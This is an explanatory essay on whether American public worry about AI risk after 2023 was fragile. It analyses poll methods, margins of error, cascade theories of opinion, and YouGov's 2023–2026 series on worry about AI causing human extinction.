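# Was Public Concern About AI Risk in 2023 Fragile? The Polling Evidence

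## The 2023 surge in AI alarm and the polls that followed it

Public concern about AI risk, as opinion polls measure it, is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will do serious harm, whether to jobs, privacy or human survival. Pollsters had asked about it occasionally for years, but they asked much more often in 2023. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists some 28 high-quality American surveys from that year up to September. Most respondents were worried and wanted caution. Nobody could tell at the time whether the worry would last, because so much of it had appeared within months, alongside a run of alarming headlines.

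The 2023 surge in alarm about AI began with ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco AI company OpenAI (2022) released as a free research preview to learn from its users. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) gives the launch date as 30 November 2022. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4, and described its performance on various professional and academic tests as human-level (quoted in Willison, 2023).

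The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, then published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported it for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The signatories wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that they were not seeking a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on sale.

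On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre also cited a recent poll as a sign that the public was coming to agree, so polls were by then part of the campaign as well as a measure of it. News organisations covered the statement at once, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) appeared the same day. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, felt obliged to respond, and the polling company YouGov (2023) quotes him as wanting to reassure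 people that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

Governments acted in the autumn. President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Its opening paragraph refers to "promise and peril" and lists fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. The participants included the United States and China (UK government, 2023).

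These dates limit what the polls can show. YouGov first asked Americans its question about human extinction on 3 April, five days after the open letter reached the newspapers. Because that series starts in the middle of the alarm, it can show whether worry later fell but not how far it had risen. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, has an earlier baseline. It asked about AI in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and repeated the question the following August. YouGov's British branch had been asking about causes of human extinction since 2016.

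### Who asked, and whom they asked

Most of the polls used either a probability sample or an opt-in sample. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. For an opt-in sample, the pollster surveys volunteers and weights their answers so that the group resembles the population.

YouGov polls volunteers from a panel that, as its *Methodology* explains, any adult living in the United States may join. Members earn points that they can exchange for small sums of money. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, describes how YouGov uses sample matching to make its respondents roughly representative of the country. YouGov first draws a random sample from a file that stands in for the population. In one April 2023 poll, that file was the American Community Survey, a large government survey. For each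 person drawn, YouGov looks through its panel for one or more volunteers who resemble that person on many characteristics. Those volunteers answer the questions, and YouGov never contacts the people in the random sample.

Matching and weighting can correct only for differences the pollster has measured. The poll of 3 April was one of YouGov's Daily Questions, which the company weights by age, gender, race, education and party, but not by familiarity with AI. Familiarity could matter, because YouGov found the same month that people who often used AI tools worried more about extinction than people who never did. If frequent users are more common among people who take online surveys for points, which nobody has shown, the published share is somewhat too high.

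Pew's method is more expensive. It recruits its American Trends Panel by drawing random home addresses from the Postal Service's list. It mails each household a letter with a small payment and invites the adult who has the next birthday; in 2023 it gave a tablet to panellists without internet access. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023), 11% responded to the recruitment surveys, 71% of those agreed to join, 49% of the joiners were still active in August 2023, and 87% of the active members answered that month's survey. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3%. Both pollsters therefore depend on unusually willing people, but Pew knows the chance each address had of being selected.

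Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* put the same questions to three samples of each kind in 2021, nearly 30,000 people in all, and compared the answers with 28 facts known from government surveys and records. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from "bogus respondents", who click "Yes" to nearly everything. Pew has a stake in the result because it runs one of the three probability panels, but it didn't create the benchmarks, and it also reports a result that favors the opt-in samples. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. In December 2023, an opt-in YouGov poll for The Economist found a startling amount of Holocaust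 denial among Americans under 30, but a Pew survey with a probability sample then got a different result, as the political science site Good Authority recounts.

The 5.8-point figure is not a measure of YouGov's error on AI, because Pew did not name the opt-in firms and their samples used simple quotas. An error that stays the same size also cancels out when YouGov's polls are compared with each other. A single pollster's series is therefore better evidence of change than of the exact level, and a gap between two pollsters' figures for the same month may reflect their methods more than public opinion.

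Some of the organisations that paid for polls also wanted a particular outcome. The clearest case is the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation and hires YouGov to do its interviewing. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, its founders describe a plan to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. This does not make the institute's numbers false, but a client chooses the topics, and YouGov lets clients decide whether and how to publish the results. In July 2023, the institute also had respondents read short arguments before answering several of its questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, describes the institute as a pro-caution advocacy organisation and says that three others, Rethink Priorities, Data for Progress and Public First,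 may have agendas too. The table draws on that list and on the pollsters' own accounts.

| Pollster | How it reached people | A poll on AI from 2023 | Cause to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Opt-in online panel | 20,810 adults, 3 April | None known; clients may have one |
| Pew Research Center | Online panel from random addresses | 11,201 adults, 31 July to 6 August | None known |
| Gallup | Online | 5,458 people | None known |
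| Monmouth University | Telephone | 805 people, January | None known |
| Quinnipiac University | Telephone | 1,819 people, May | None known |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Online | 4,415 people, May | None known |
| Rethink Priorities | Online | 2,444 adults, 14 April | Possible |
| AI Policy Institute | YouGov's online respondents | 1,001 voters, 18 to 21 July | Campaigns for regulation |

### Three ways to ask again

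Pollsters usually track opinion over time with repeated cross-sections, putting the same question to a new sample each time. YouGov, for example, asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 and another 1,989 on 20 November how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Two such polls show only the net change in opinion. If 40 in every 100 people are worried in April, and by November 15 of them have stopped worrying and 15 others have started, both polls will find 40%, although 30 in every 100 people have changed their minds.

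To see those 30, a researcher needs a panel study, which interviews the same people more than once and compares each person's answers over time. Pew and YouGov both keep panels in the sense of a standing pool of respondents, but the trends they usually publish compare one month's total with another's, so those trends are best treated as repeated cross-sections. Pew was still using its pool in February 2026. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 5,119 members that month, with 189 interviewed by telephone, whereas the 2023 survey was entirely online.

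In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question, so any gap between the groups larger than chance must come from the wording. YouGov ran one on the proposed six-month pause between 7 and 11 April 2023. One group read only the question of whether they supported a pause. Another first read about the technology leaders' letter and the fears expressed in it, and a third read about both the letter and its critics.

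### How far chance alone can move a poll

Any sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a share p (written as a decimal) and n respondents, it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root of p(1 − p)/n is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. In 95% of random samples, the result falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.0158. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. The margin is widest at 50% and falls to 1.9 points at 10%.

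Weighting makes the margin of error larger. When some respondents count for more than others, a few people's answers have more influence on the result, and the poll is less precise. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. With a design effect of 1.5, the 3.1-point margin becomes 3.8. The correction was substantial in Pew's August 2023 survey. The plain formula gives a margin of 0.9 points for 11,201 people, but Pew reports 1.4, which implies a design effect of about 2.3. The survey was therefore about as precise as an unweighted one of 4,900 people.

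The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. For independent samples, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For two polls of 1,000 people, that is 4.4 points before any weighting, so a four-point fall between them could be chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* therefore recommends looking at a whole series of polls, in which several small moves in one direction can add up to a real trend. By the same calculation, if YouGov's split ballot divided its 1,000 respondents into three equal groups, the results for two wordings had to differ by more than about 7.6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

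Strictly, this arithmetic does not apply to polls of volunteers. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, restricts the margin to samples in which everyone had a known chance of selection. YouGov publishes margins anyway, and pollsters still dispute the practice. At the association's conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) reminded colleagues that AAPOR's guidance calls it "misleading". For opt-in polls, the margin is best treated as a minimum estimate of the error. A change smaller than the margin is not evidence that opinion shifted, and a larger one may still have causes other than a change of mind.

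### Three possible answers

People may have heard about AI in 2023, formed a stable view and kept it. If so, the share of worried respondents should stay roughly level after news coverage fades, and people interviewed twice should mostly give the same answers.

The concern may also have had low salience, meaning that it mattered little to people compared with other issues. People may sincerely tell a pollster that AI worries them and then not think about it again until they are next polled. They would seldom name AI as the country's most important problem. The AI Policy Institute had every reason to think otherwise, but it conceded at its launch that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

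The remaining possibility is that the concern was easily reversed. Cascade models, in which people follow what others did before them regardless of their own evidence, predict this kind of fragility, where a widely shared view flips after a small contrary signal.

Public concern about AI can be stable and still have low salience, because people can keep giving the same answer without giving the issue much weight. A voter can dislike changing the clocks for thirty years and never base a vote on it. One would expect steady poll results if opinion were firm, but also if it were fragile and nothing had yet disturbed it. The polls after 2023 can distinguish these two cases only where people encountered some reason to stop worrying, either in the news or in an experiment.

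## What cascade models predict about public opinion

The idea that a widely shared view can be fragile comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) tried to explain why people in a group so often behave alike, and why their shared behaviour can change very quickly. For example, American students protested in the 1960s but were quiet by the 1980s, and the rejection of communism spread rapidly from Poland to other Eastern European countries. Economists already had explanations for conformity: groups punish dissenters, doing what others do is often practical, and many people like to fit in. But these pressures grow as more people join, so they should make a large consensus hard to shift.

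The three economists proposed that people also copy one another to get information. Everyone in their model wants to make the right choice, reasons correctly from what they can see, and isn't afraid of standing out, yet a cascade still forms. The economists call this an informational cascade.

### Two signatures are enough

Suppose people in a line decide one after another whether to sign a petition for a pause in AI development. The economists' model applies more generally to adopting or rejecting some behaviour. Signing is right if AI is dangerous and wrong if it is not, and both possibilities start out equally likely. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence nobody else can see, such as their own experience with a chatbot. A positive signal points to danger and a negative one to safety, and either kind is right 60% of the time. Each person can also see who ahead of them signed,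 but not why. Anyone still undecided after weighing all this follows their own signal.

The first person signs if their signal is positive. The signature gives that signal away, so the public belief, meaning the probability of danger judged only from what everyone can see, rises from 50% to 60%. The second person also signs if their signal is positive. A negative signal would cancel out the first person's positive one and leave the second person undecided, and they would then go by their own signal and refuse. A second signature therefore reveals a second positive signal. Two positive signals in a row have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if AI is dangerous and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it is not, so the public belief becomes

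0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

Suppose the third person has a negative signal. It cancels only one of the two positive signals, which leaves the probability of danger at 60%, so the third person signs anyway. Everyone later in line knows that the third person would have signed with either signal, so the third signature gives them no new information. Each of them then faces the same choice as the third person, and a petition with a thousand signatures contains the evidence of only two people.

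Cascades of this kind start early. Two people deciding in turn from an even position have the same signal 52% of the time, and after ten people have decided, there is a 97% chance that a cascade has begun. The cascade may well be mistaken. When everyone signs a petition against a technology at a public belief of 69% that it is dangerous, the technology is harmless in 31% of cases. The order of the signals also matters. Everybody signs if two people with positive signals decide before two with negative signals, but nobody signs if the order is reversed. People who could see one another's signals would almost certainly find the right answer eventually.

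### What one contrary report does

Suppose that a thousand people have signed the petition when a report finds that AI is safe. The report is a public signal, meaning evidence that everyone can see, and it is right 60% of the time, like each person's private signal. It cancels one of the two positive signals behind the petition and lowers the public belief to 60%. If the next person has a negative signal, they are now undecided, so they follow their own evidence and refuse to sign, which breaks the cascade.

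| What everyone has seen | Public belief in danger | Belief of a person with a positive signal | Belief of a person with a negative signal | Next person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% | 40% | Depends on their signal |
| One signature | 60% | 69% | 50% | Depends on their signal |
| Two signatures | 69% | 77% | 60% | Signs either way |
| A thousand signatures | 69% | 77% | 60% | Signs either way |
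| A thousand signatures and one contrary report | 60% | 69% | 50% | Depends on their signal |

The rule that undecided people follow their own signal comes from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues. They call a cascade fragile if one public signal, as reliable as a single person's private signal, could make the next person's choice depend on their own evidence again. In the 1992 version, undecided people choose at random, so a second signature is weaker evidence of a positive signal. The public belief then stops at about 63%, and a report somewhat less reliable than one person's own evidence is enough to break the cascade.

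A broken cascade can resume or reverse. If the next person after the report has a positive signal, they sign, and the cascade resumes. With no further news, the line in this example returns to signing in 76% of cases and switches to refusing in the other 24%. It would take four such reports in a row to switch everyone to refusing at once. The model therefore predicts that a consensus will be sensitive to small pieces of news, but not that it will collapse.

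Behaviour can also reverse without contrary evidence. In a 1992 numerical example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, private signals are right 90% of the time, and after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes. The crowd changes its behaviour more than 9% of the time. This is because people who know that their consensus rests on little evidence consult their own signals again when they suspect that circumstances have changed, and those signals are sometimes wrong.

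### When a cascade is not fragile

The fragility result depends on people having few ways to express what they think and on nobody knowing very much. Bikhchandani and colleagues (2021) review what happens when either condition fails.

If people wrote down the exact probability they gave to danger instead of signing or refusing, each number would reveal the writer's signal, and no cascade could start. Evidence would build up along the line, and people far down it would come close to the truth. But with any finite number of choices, a cascade eventually forms if everybody's evidence is limited in strength.

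The result also changes if each person has even a small chance of holding extremely strong evidence. Eventually someone with such evidence acts against a mistaken consensus, and the people who come after infer that this person had a good reason. The mistaken consensus can therefore last a very long time, but not forever. The economists concede that no data could distinguish a world where such evidence is extremely rare from one where it does not exist.

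A crowd can correct a mistaken consensus if some people ignore what others do and act on their own evidence, even when that evidence is ordinary. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) studies people who choose one after another, each with some chance of acting only on their own signal, when nobody can tell who is doing so. If that chance shrinks at the right rate further down the line, mistaken cascades break, and the probability of error falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of people who have chosen. Laboratory experiments by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt give the assumption some support. Most of their participants reasoned as the cascade model assumes, but many did not, and these often relied on their own information. In such a population, an old consensus deserves more trust than a new one because people acting on their own signals have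 had longer to overturn it if it was wrong.

People often treat copied opinions as if they were independent, a mistake described in the 2021 review. This could make a cascade harder to reverse without making the belief any better founded. Someone who took a thousand signatures for a thousand separate pieces of evidence would be virtually certain that AI was dangerous, and one contrary report would not change their mind. The model predicts fragility only if people understand that most of the crowd is copying. That is probably its weakest assumption when applied to the general public, few of whom discount a popular opinion so carefully.

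### Repetition and reputation

Alarm about a risk mostly spreads through news and conversation, and people care what others will think of them if they don't share it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein added both elements to the theory to explain why Americans had sometimes demanded expensive action against small risks. Their main example was Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood near Niagara Falls that became a national scandal in the late 1970s.

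Kuran and Sunstein started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each news report about a danger makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more plausible. More people then talk about it, which makes it even easier to recall. They called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade and divided it into an informational and a reputational part.

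In the informational part of a cascade, people change their minds. A resident hears that her friends believe the canal is causing cancer, and she believes it too because she doubts they can all be wrong. In the reputational part, people change only what they say. A neighbour who thinks the danger is exaggerated keeps quiet, or joins in, so that nobody will call him callous. Each part strengthens the other. A newcomer who hears only alarm, and doesn't know that some of it is insincere, becomes sincerely alarmed.

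Campaigners can set off such a cascade deliberately by publicising striking cases. Kuran and Sunstein call these campaigners availability entrepreneurs, and the organisations behind the 2023 open letter and extinction statement fit the description. Kuran and Sunstein think that many such campaigners, perhaps most, more or less believe their own warnings, and that their campaigns sometimes draw attention to real dangers that everybody has neglected.

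Their theory allows for alarm either to last or to collapse suddenly. An availability cascade can continue after the evidence that started it has been discredited, because a single doubter who speaks up becomes unpopular without changing anyone's mind. Over time, people stop having the doubts they once kept to themselves. Two decades after scientists had found the alleged health hazards at Love Canal to be largely unfounded, the name still made people think of ruthless companies and poisoned families. But a public consensus that conceals many private doubts can also collapse after a minor event, once a few people speak openly and others discover that they are not alone.

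Kuran and Sunstein's account of the informational part also contains a tension. They write that a claim seems more valid as more people believe it, and that people's doubts may disappear entirely. Yet they call the resulting belief fragile because it rests on little information, citing Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In the economists' model, however, one report can break the cascade because confidence stops rising after the second signature. People whose confidence kept growing would be much harder to dissuade. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that a belief picked up from others "may run very deep". So even if the public learned to worry about AI from the news, that would not show that the worry was shallow.

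### A rise that needs no cascade

People may also have become more worried in 2023 because of new evidence. Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT, and a person who had never seen a computer write a competent essay had good reason to revise their opinion of what AI might do next. Kuran and Sunstein write more generally that if everyone responded to new information in the same way and at the same time, opinion would shift collectively without a cascade, since each person would have responded independently.

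A jump in worry after the release of ChatGPT fits both explanations. YouGov found more worry among frequent users of AI tools, which suggests that direct experience played a part. However, people who were already interested in AI and its dangers may have been quicker to try them.

The explanations differ more clearly in what should happen afterwards. Suppose AI is dangerous and a thousand people have pooled signals that are each right 60% of the time. About 600 signals are positive and 400 negative, a surplus of 200. One contrary report reduces the surplus to 199 and changes nobody's mind, whereas in the cascade the same report reduces the surplus from two to one.

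Trust in experts falls somewhere between independent judgement and copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else follows immediately. Suppose the first person to sign a public warning is a scientist who is right 70% of the time. The public belief rises to 70%, and an ordinary person whose own evidence points the other way still does better to follow the scientist. If an equally reliable scientist then publicly disagrees, the public belief returns to 50%. Alarm based on trust in experts should therefore survive casual criticism but weaken when comparable experts dissent. The number of experts who agree can also mislead. The list of signatories to the open letter of March 2023 does not show how many judged the matter for themselves and how many trusted the names above theirs.

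### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a stable view, low salience and a cascade with the possibility that people were updating on evidence. People who updated in 2023 could also have held stable views afterwards.

| Kind of evidence | Stable view | Low salience | Cascade | Updating on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings | The total stays level after coverage fades, and most people repeat their answers | The total may stay level while individuals waver | The total stays level until contrary news, then changes suddenly | The total moves as evidence accumulates in either direction |
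| Changes of wording | Small differences | Large differences, because people have given the issue little thought | Large differences when a question mentions what other people believe | Differences mainly when a question supplies new facts |
| Counterarguments | Little effect | A noticeable effect that soon fades | A large effect, even from a weak argument | An effect in proportion to the argument's strength |
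| Salience | May be high or low | Few people name AI as an important problem | No prediction from the 1992 model; an availability cascade should raise salience while coverage lasts | May be high or low |
| Contrary news | A small fall | A small fall, because few people notice | A large, fast fall after modest news | A large fall only after strong news |

In the 1992 model, one unreliable contrary report reduces support by at least 40 percentage points. Suppose a pollster asks everybody in the line at the same moment whether they would sign. During the cascade, they all say yes. After the contrary report, only people with positive signals do, which is 60% of the line if AI is dangerous and 40% if it is not. Members of a real public hold evidence of very different strength, so support would not fall by exactly these amounts. Still, a cascade should produce a fall well beyond the four points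 or so by which two ordinary polls can differ through chance.

Wording experiments are harder to interpret, because low salience and a cascade both predict large effects. People who have not thought much about a subject give unstable answers to survey questions about it. A wording effect points to a cascade only if it depends on being told who else is worried. People in a cascade should respond strongly to the version of YouGov's split ballot on the six-month pause that mentioned the open letter's critics, but so might people who had never considered the question. A difference between respondents who saw different versions therefore could not distinguish a cascade from low salience.

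A cascade can occur even if the public remains divided. In the basic model, everyone ends up making the same choice, but polls in 2023 found that many Americans were worried about AI and a sizeable minority were not. Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, distinguishes strong cascades, in which everyone follows, from weak ones. In a weak cascade, people weigh their own preference against the share of the population that disagrees, and those who care least about public opinion hold out, so the share of followers settles below 100%. Kuran and Sunstein also expect some cascades to spread through one social group but not another. Either pattern would look like an ordinary split in a national poll.

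### How well a poll can test for a cascade

Steady poll results cannot rule out a cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their review as a position of "precarious stability". Opinion after contrary news is a useful test only if people notice the news and believe it. In an example from Kuran and Sunstein, a chemical industry spokesman assures the public that a waste site is safe, but most listeners discount him because of his employer's interests, and some become more suspicious. Similarly, a reassuring statement from an AI company might have no effect on worry even if the worry were fragile. The case against a cascade would be much stronger if opinion held steady after independent scientists expressed well-publicised doubts about AI risk.

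A gradual decline in concern would also be ambiguous. Cascade models predict an abrupt change after a piece of news. A slow fall over several years could mean that there was less coverage and the danger came to mind less easily, or that people had used AI for years without coming to harm, which is some evidence about the risk.

Public worry about AI also only partly fits the situations the model describes. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for examples in which people act one after another, combine their own information with what they see others do, and face no penalty for dissent. People do hear one by one that others are worried about AI, but they hear it through conversation and the press, where they also hear the reasons. Being worried is also barely an action, since someone who tells a pollster that AI is worrying risks nothing if they are wrong, whereas a farmer who copies his neighbour's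 choice of seed could lose a harvest.

Poll respondents answer privately, which removes most of the reputational pressure. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls to governments for this reason. If people had expressed alarm about AI in 2023 mainly to protect their reputations, anonymous surveys should have found much less of it than the public debate suggested. They found a lot of it, which is evidence against a purely reputational cascade. The results are still consistent with an informational cascade, in which people sincerely hold the beliefs they have copied.

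The protection is weaker in telephone polls. Kuran and Sunstein cite research in which Black Americans gave less liberal answers on subjects like police brutality when they believed the interviewer was white. If worry is much higher in Monmouth's and Quinnipiac's telephone polls than in the online polls, that might be a sign of social pressure, but the samples differ in so many other ways that the comparison could only be suggestive.

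Polls can also change the opinions they measure. In the petition example, everyone signs during the cascade, but people with positive signals put the probability of danger at 77% and people with negative signals put it at 60%. If a pollster asked a thousand people for this probability and published their answers, everyone could use the information the cascade had hidden to work out which signal was more common. Publishing detailed polls repeatedly over several years should therefore make a purely informational cascade harder to sustain.

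Published results seldom provide that much detail. YouGov offered respondents a few degrees of concern, but a headline that combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned puts the 77% and the 60% back into one group. Readers learn that many others are worried but not how much evidence those people have. Such a headline can encourage copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues suspected this from research on American presidential campaigns, in which favourable poll results led respondents to rate a candidate more highly. Campaigners were already citing polls in May 2023, so some people who answered later surveys may have heard that the public was worried.

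## Worry about human extinction, measured from 2023 to 2026

Many Americans already worried that AI might end humanity before the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. In January 2023, two months before the letter, a Monmouth University poll of 805 people found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015. Chance alone would not easily produce an 11-point rise. ChatGPT, released about two months before the later poll, may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain the 44% who were worried in 2015. Publicity may have contributed to that figure too, since Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both given widely reported warnings about AI in 2014.

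YouGov's British branch found a later and steeper rise when it asked people to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in 2022 and 17% in 2023. Because the list also includes nuclear war and climate change, someone can be quite worried about AI and never pick it. The two countries may differ, but most likely the alarm of 2023 led many people who already thought AI dangerous to rank it higher among the dangers. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans the same question in August 2025, 16% chose AI. That is close to the British figure from two years earlier, but it can't show whether British worry lasted.

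### One question, asked seven times

On 3 April 2023, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The answers to this question are the best evidence on what happened after the alarm. From here on, "extinction worry" means the share who are very or somewhat concerned.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Concerned | Very concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
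|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | 19% | 40% | 13% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | 18% | – | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | 18% | 47% | 11% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | – | – | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | 14% | 49% | about 14% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | 16% | – | – |
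| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | 18% | 38% | 18% |

The December 2024 figure comes from a summary of YouGov's research by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and the overall 2026 figure comes from YouGov (2026). YouGov gives the results of each of the two 2023 daily polls as five unlabeled percentages. Its article on the April poll identifies the first two as "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and the other three fit the order of answers in the 2026 questionnaire.

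Worry about human extinction fell by ten points in twenty months and then recovered nearly all of the loss. To interpret these changes, we need to know how much the figure depends on how YouGov asked the question and how much of the movement is due to chance.

### The questions that came before

In the poll of 3 April, YouGov asked about extinction third. It first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, and then whether people supported a pause in AI development. The pause question quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" from the open letter, which nudged respondents towards thinking about catastrophe before they reached the extinction question.

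After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov changed the design and ran a second poll within days. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause later. YouGov first asked how likely the human race was to end within various periods, from ten years to a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. It then asked how likely each of nine possible causes was, including AI, and asked about concern only if respondents hadn't called that cause impossible. One in ten said that AI could not possibly end humanity. YouGov kept them in the total, so the 46% is a share of all respondents. The share was about 51% among those asked how concerned they were about AI.

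In the second poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, almost the same as in the first. YouGov notes that another company, Conjointly, got similar answers to the question. The frightening preamble seems to have made little difference, but with 1,000 people in the second poll, an effect of up to about four points could have gone undetected. YouGov also made all its changes at once, so dropping the preamble may have lowered concern while the list of ways humanity could die out raised it.

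There is some evidence of that second effect. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI and far fewer than the 66% concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. This is illogical, because human extinction in general includes extinction by AI or nuclear weapons. YouGov attributes the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that includes it, so naming a cause creates some of the concern.

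Other answers in the same poll suggest how readily people say they are concerned. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine causes. These people would probably say they were concerned about AI in any year, so they inflate the level of extinction worry and make it look steadier over time than it is among everyone else.

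### Which changes are larger than chance

YouGov's weighting makes its polls less precise than their size suggests, and the 2026 survey allows a reader to work out by how much. The weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.809. A common approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of that figure:

1 + 0.809² = 1.65

The unadjusted margin of error for 1,099 people is 3.0 points. Multiplying it by the square root of the design effect, 1.65, gives the 3.8 points that YouGov reports. The calculations below apply the same design effect to the whole series, which is a guess for the daily polls because they use simpler weights.

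The fall from 46% to 43% during 2023 is the hardest to judge. Before any correction for weighting, the ratio of the fall to its standard error is

0.03 / √(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989) = 0.03 / 0.0116 = 2.6

A ratio above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. A design effect of 1.5 lowers the ratio to 2.1, and one of 1.65 lowers it to 2.0. Rounding adds uncertainty because each total is the sum of two whole numbers. If the true fall was two points, the ratio is only 1.3. The date also makes the result harder to interpret. On 20 November, OpenAI was in a very public crisis after its board had dismissed the chief executive three days earlier, and nobody knows how that affected people's answers.

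The next decline is much clearer. Worry about extinction fell seven points between November 2023 and December 2024, and the margin of error for that difference is 4.6 points. Between 3 April 2023 and December 2024, worry fell ten points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

The one-point rise by March 2025 is too small to be meaningful. YouGov then reported an increase from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, just outside the margin of error of 5.2 points. The further two-point rise by April 2026 could easily be chance, but the full eight-point rise from March 2025 to April 2026 probably was not. The first and last readings, three years apart, differ by one point, with a margin of error of 3.9. On this evidence, Americans were about as worried in the spring of 2026 as in the week after the open letter.

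### Where the lost worriers went

The clearest change during 2023 was a rise in the share of people who were "not at all concerned", from 17% in April to 23% in November, which is more than twice the margin of error for that difference. The combined share who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned rose from 40% to 47%. Worry fell by about three points and uncertainty by about two, so the unconcerned share seems to have grown as both of those shrank, with rounding accounting for the remainder. Repeated cross-sections can't show whether anybody went directly from worried to unworried, but if people had simply lost interest, they would more likely have moved towards "not sure".

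YouGov found that 49% of respondents were unconcerned in March 2025 and 38% a year later. The share who were unsure rose to 18% over the same period. Among people with an opinion, 53% were worried in April 2023, 48% in November 2023, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026.

The recovery in extinction worry doesn't seem to be part of a general turn against AI. Worry rose by eight points between YouGov's March 2025 and April 2026 surveys, but the shares of people who picked "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%) to describe their feelings about advances in AI were the same in both.

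Familiarity with AI did not reliably reduce worry either. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reports a similar pattern from December 2024, when worry was at its lowest in the series. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were worried, compared with 36% overall. Age complicates the comparison because young people use AI more and were also more worried. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 30% of those over 65.

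### A change of format in the middle

YouGov changed the design of its polls between 2023 and 2024. The polls of 3 April and 20 November 2023 covered all adults, and at least the first was very short. The later surveys are long questionnaires about AI, and from March 2025 YouGov describes their respondents as adult citizens.

Leaving out non-citizens can't change the result much. They make up less than a tenth of American adults, so even if the share who worried were 20 points higher among them than among citizens, excluding them would lower the total by less than two points.

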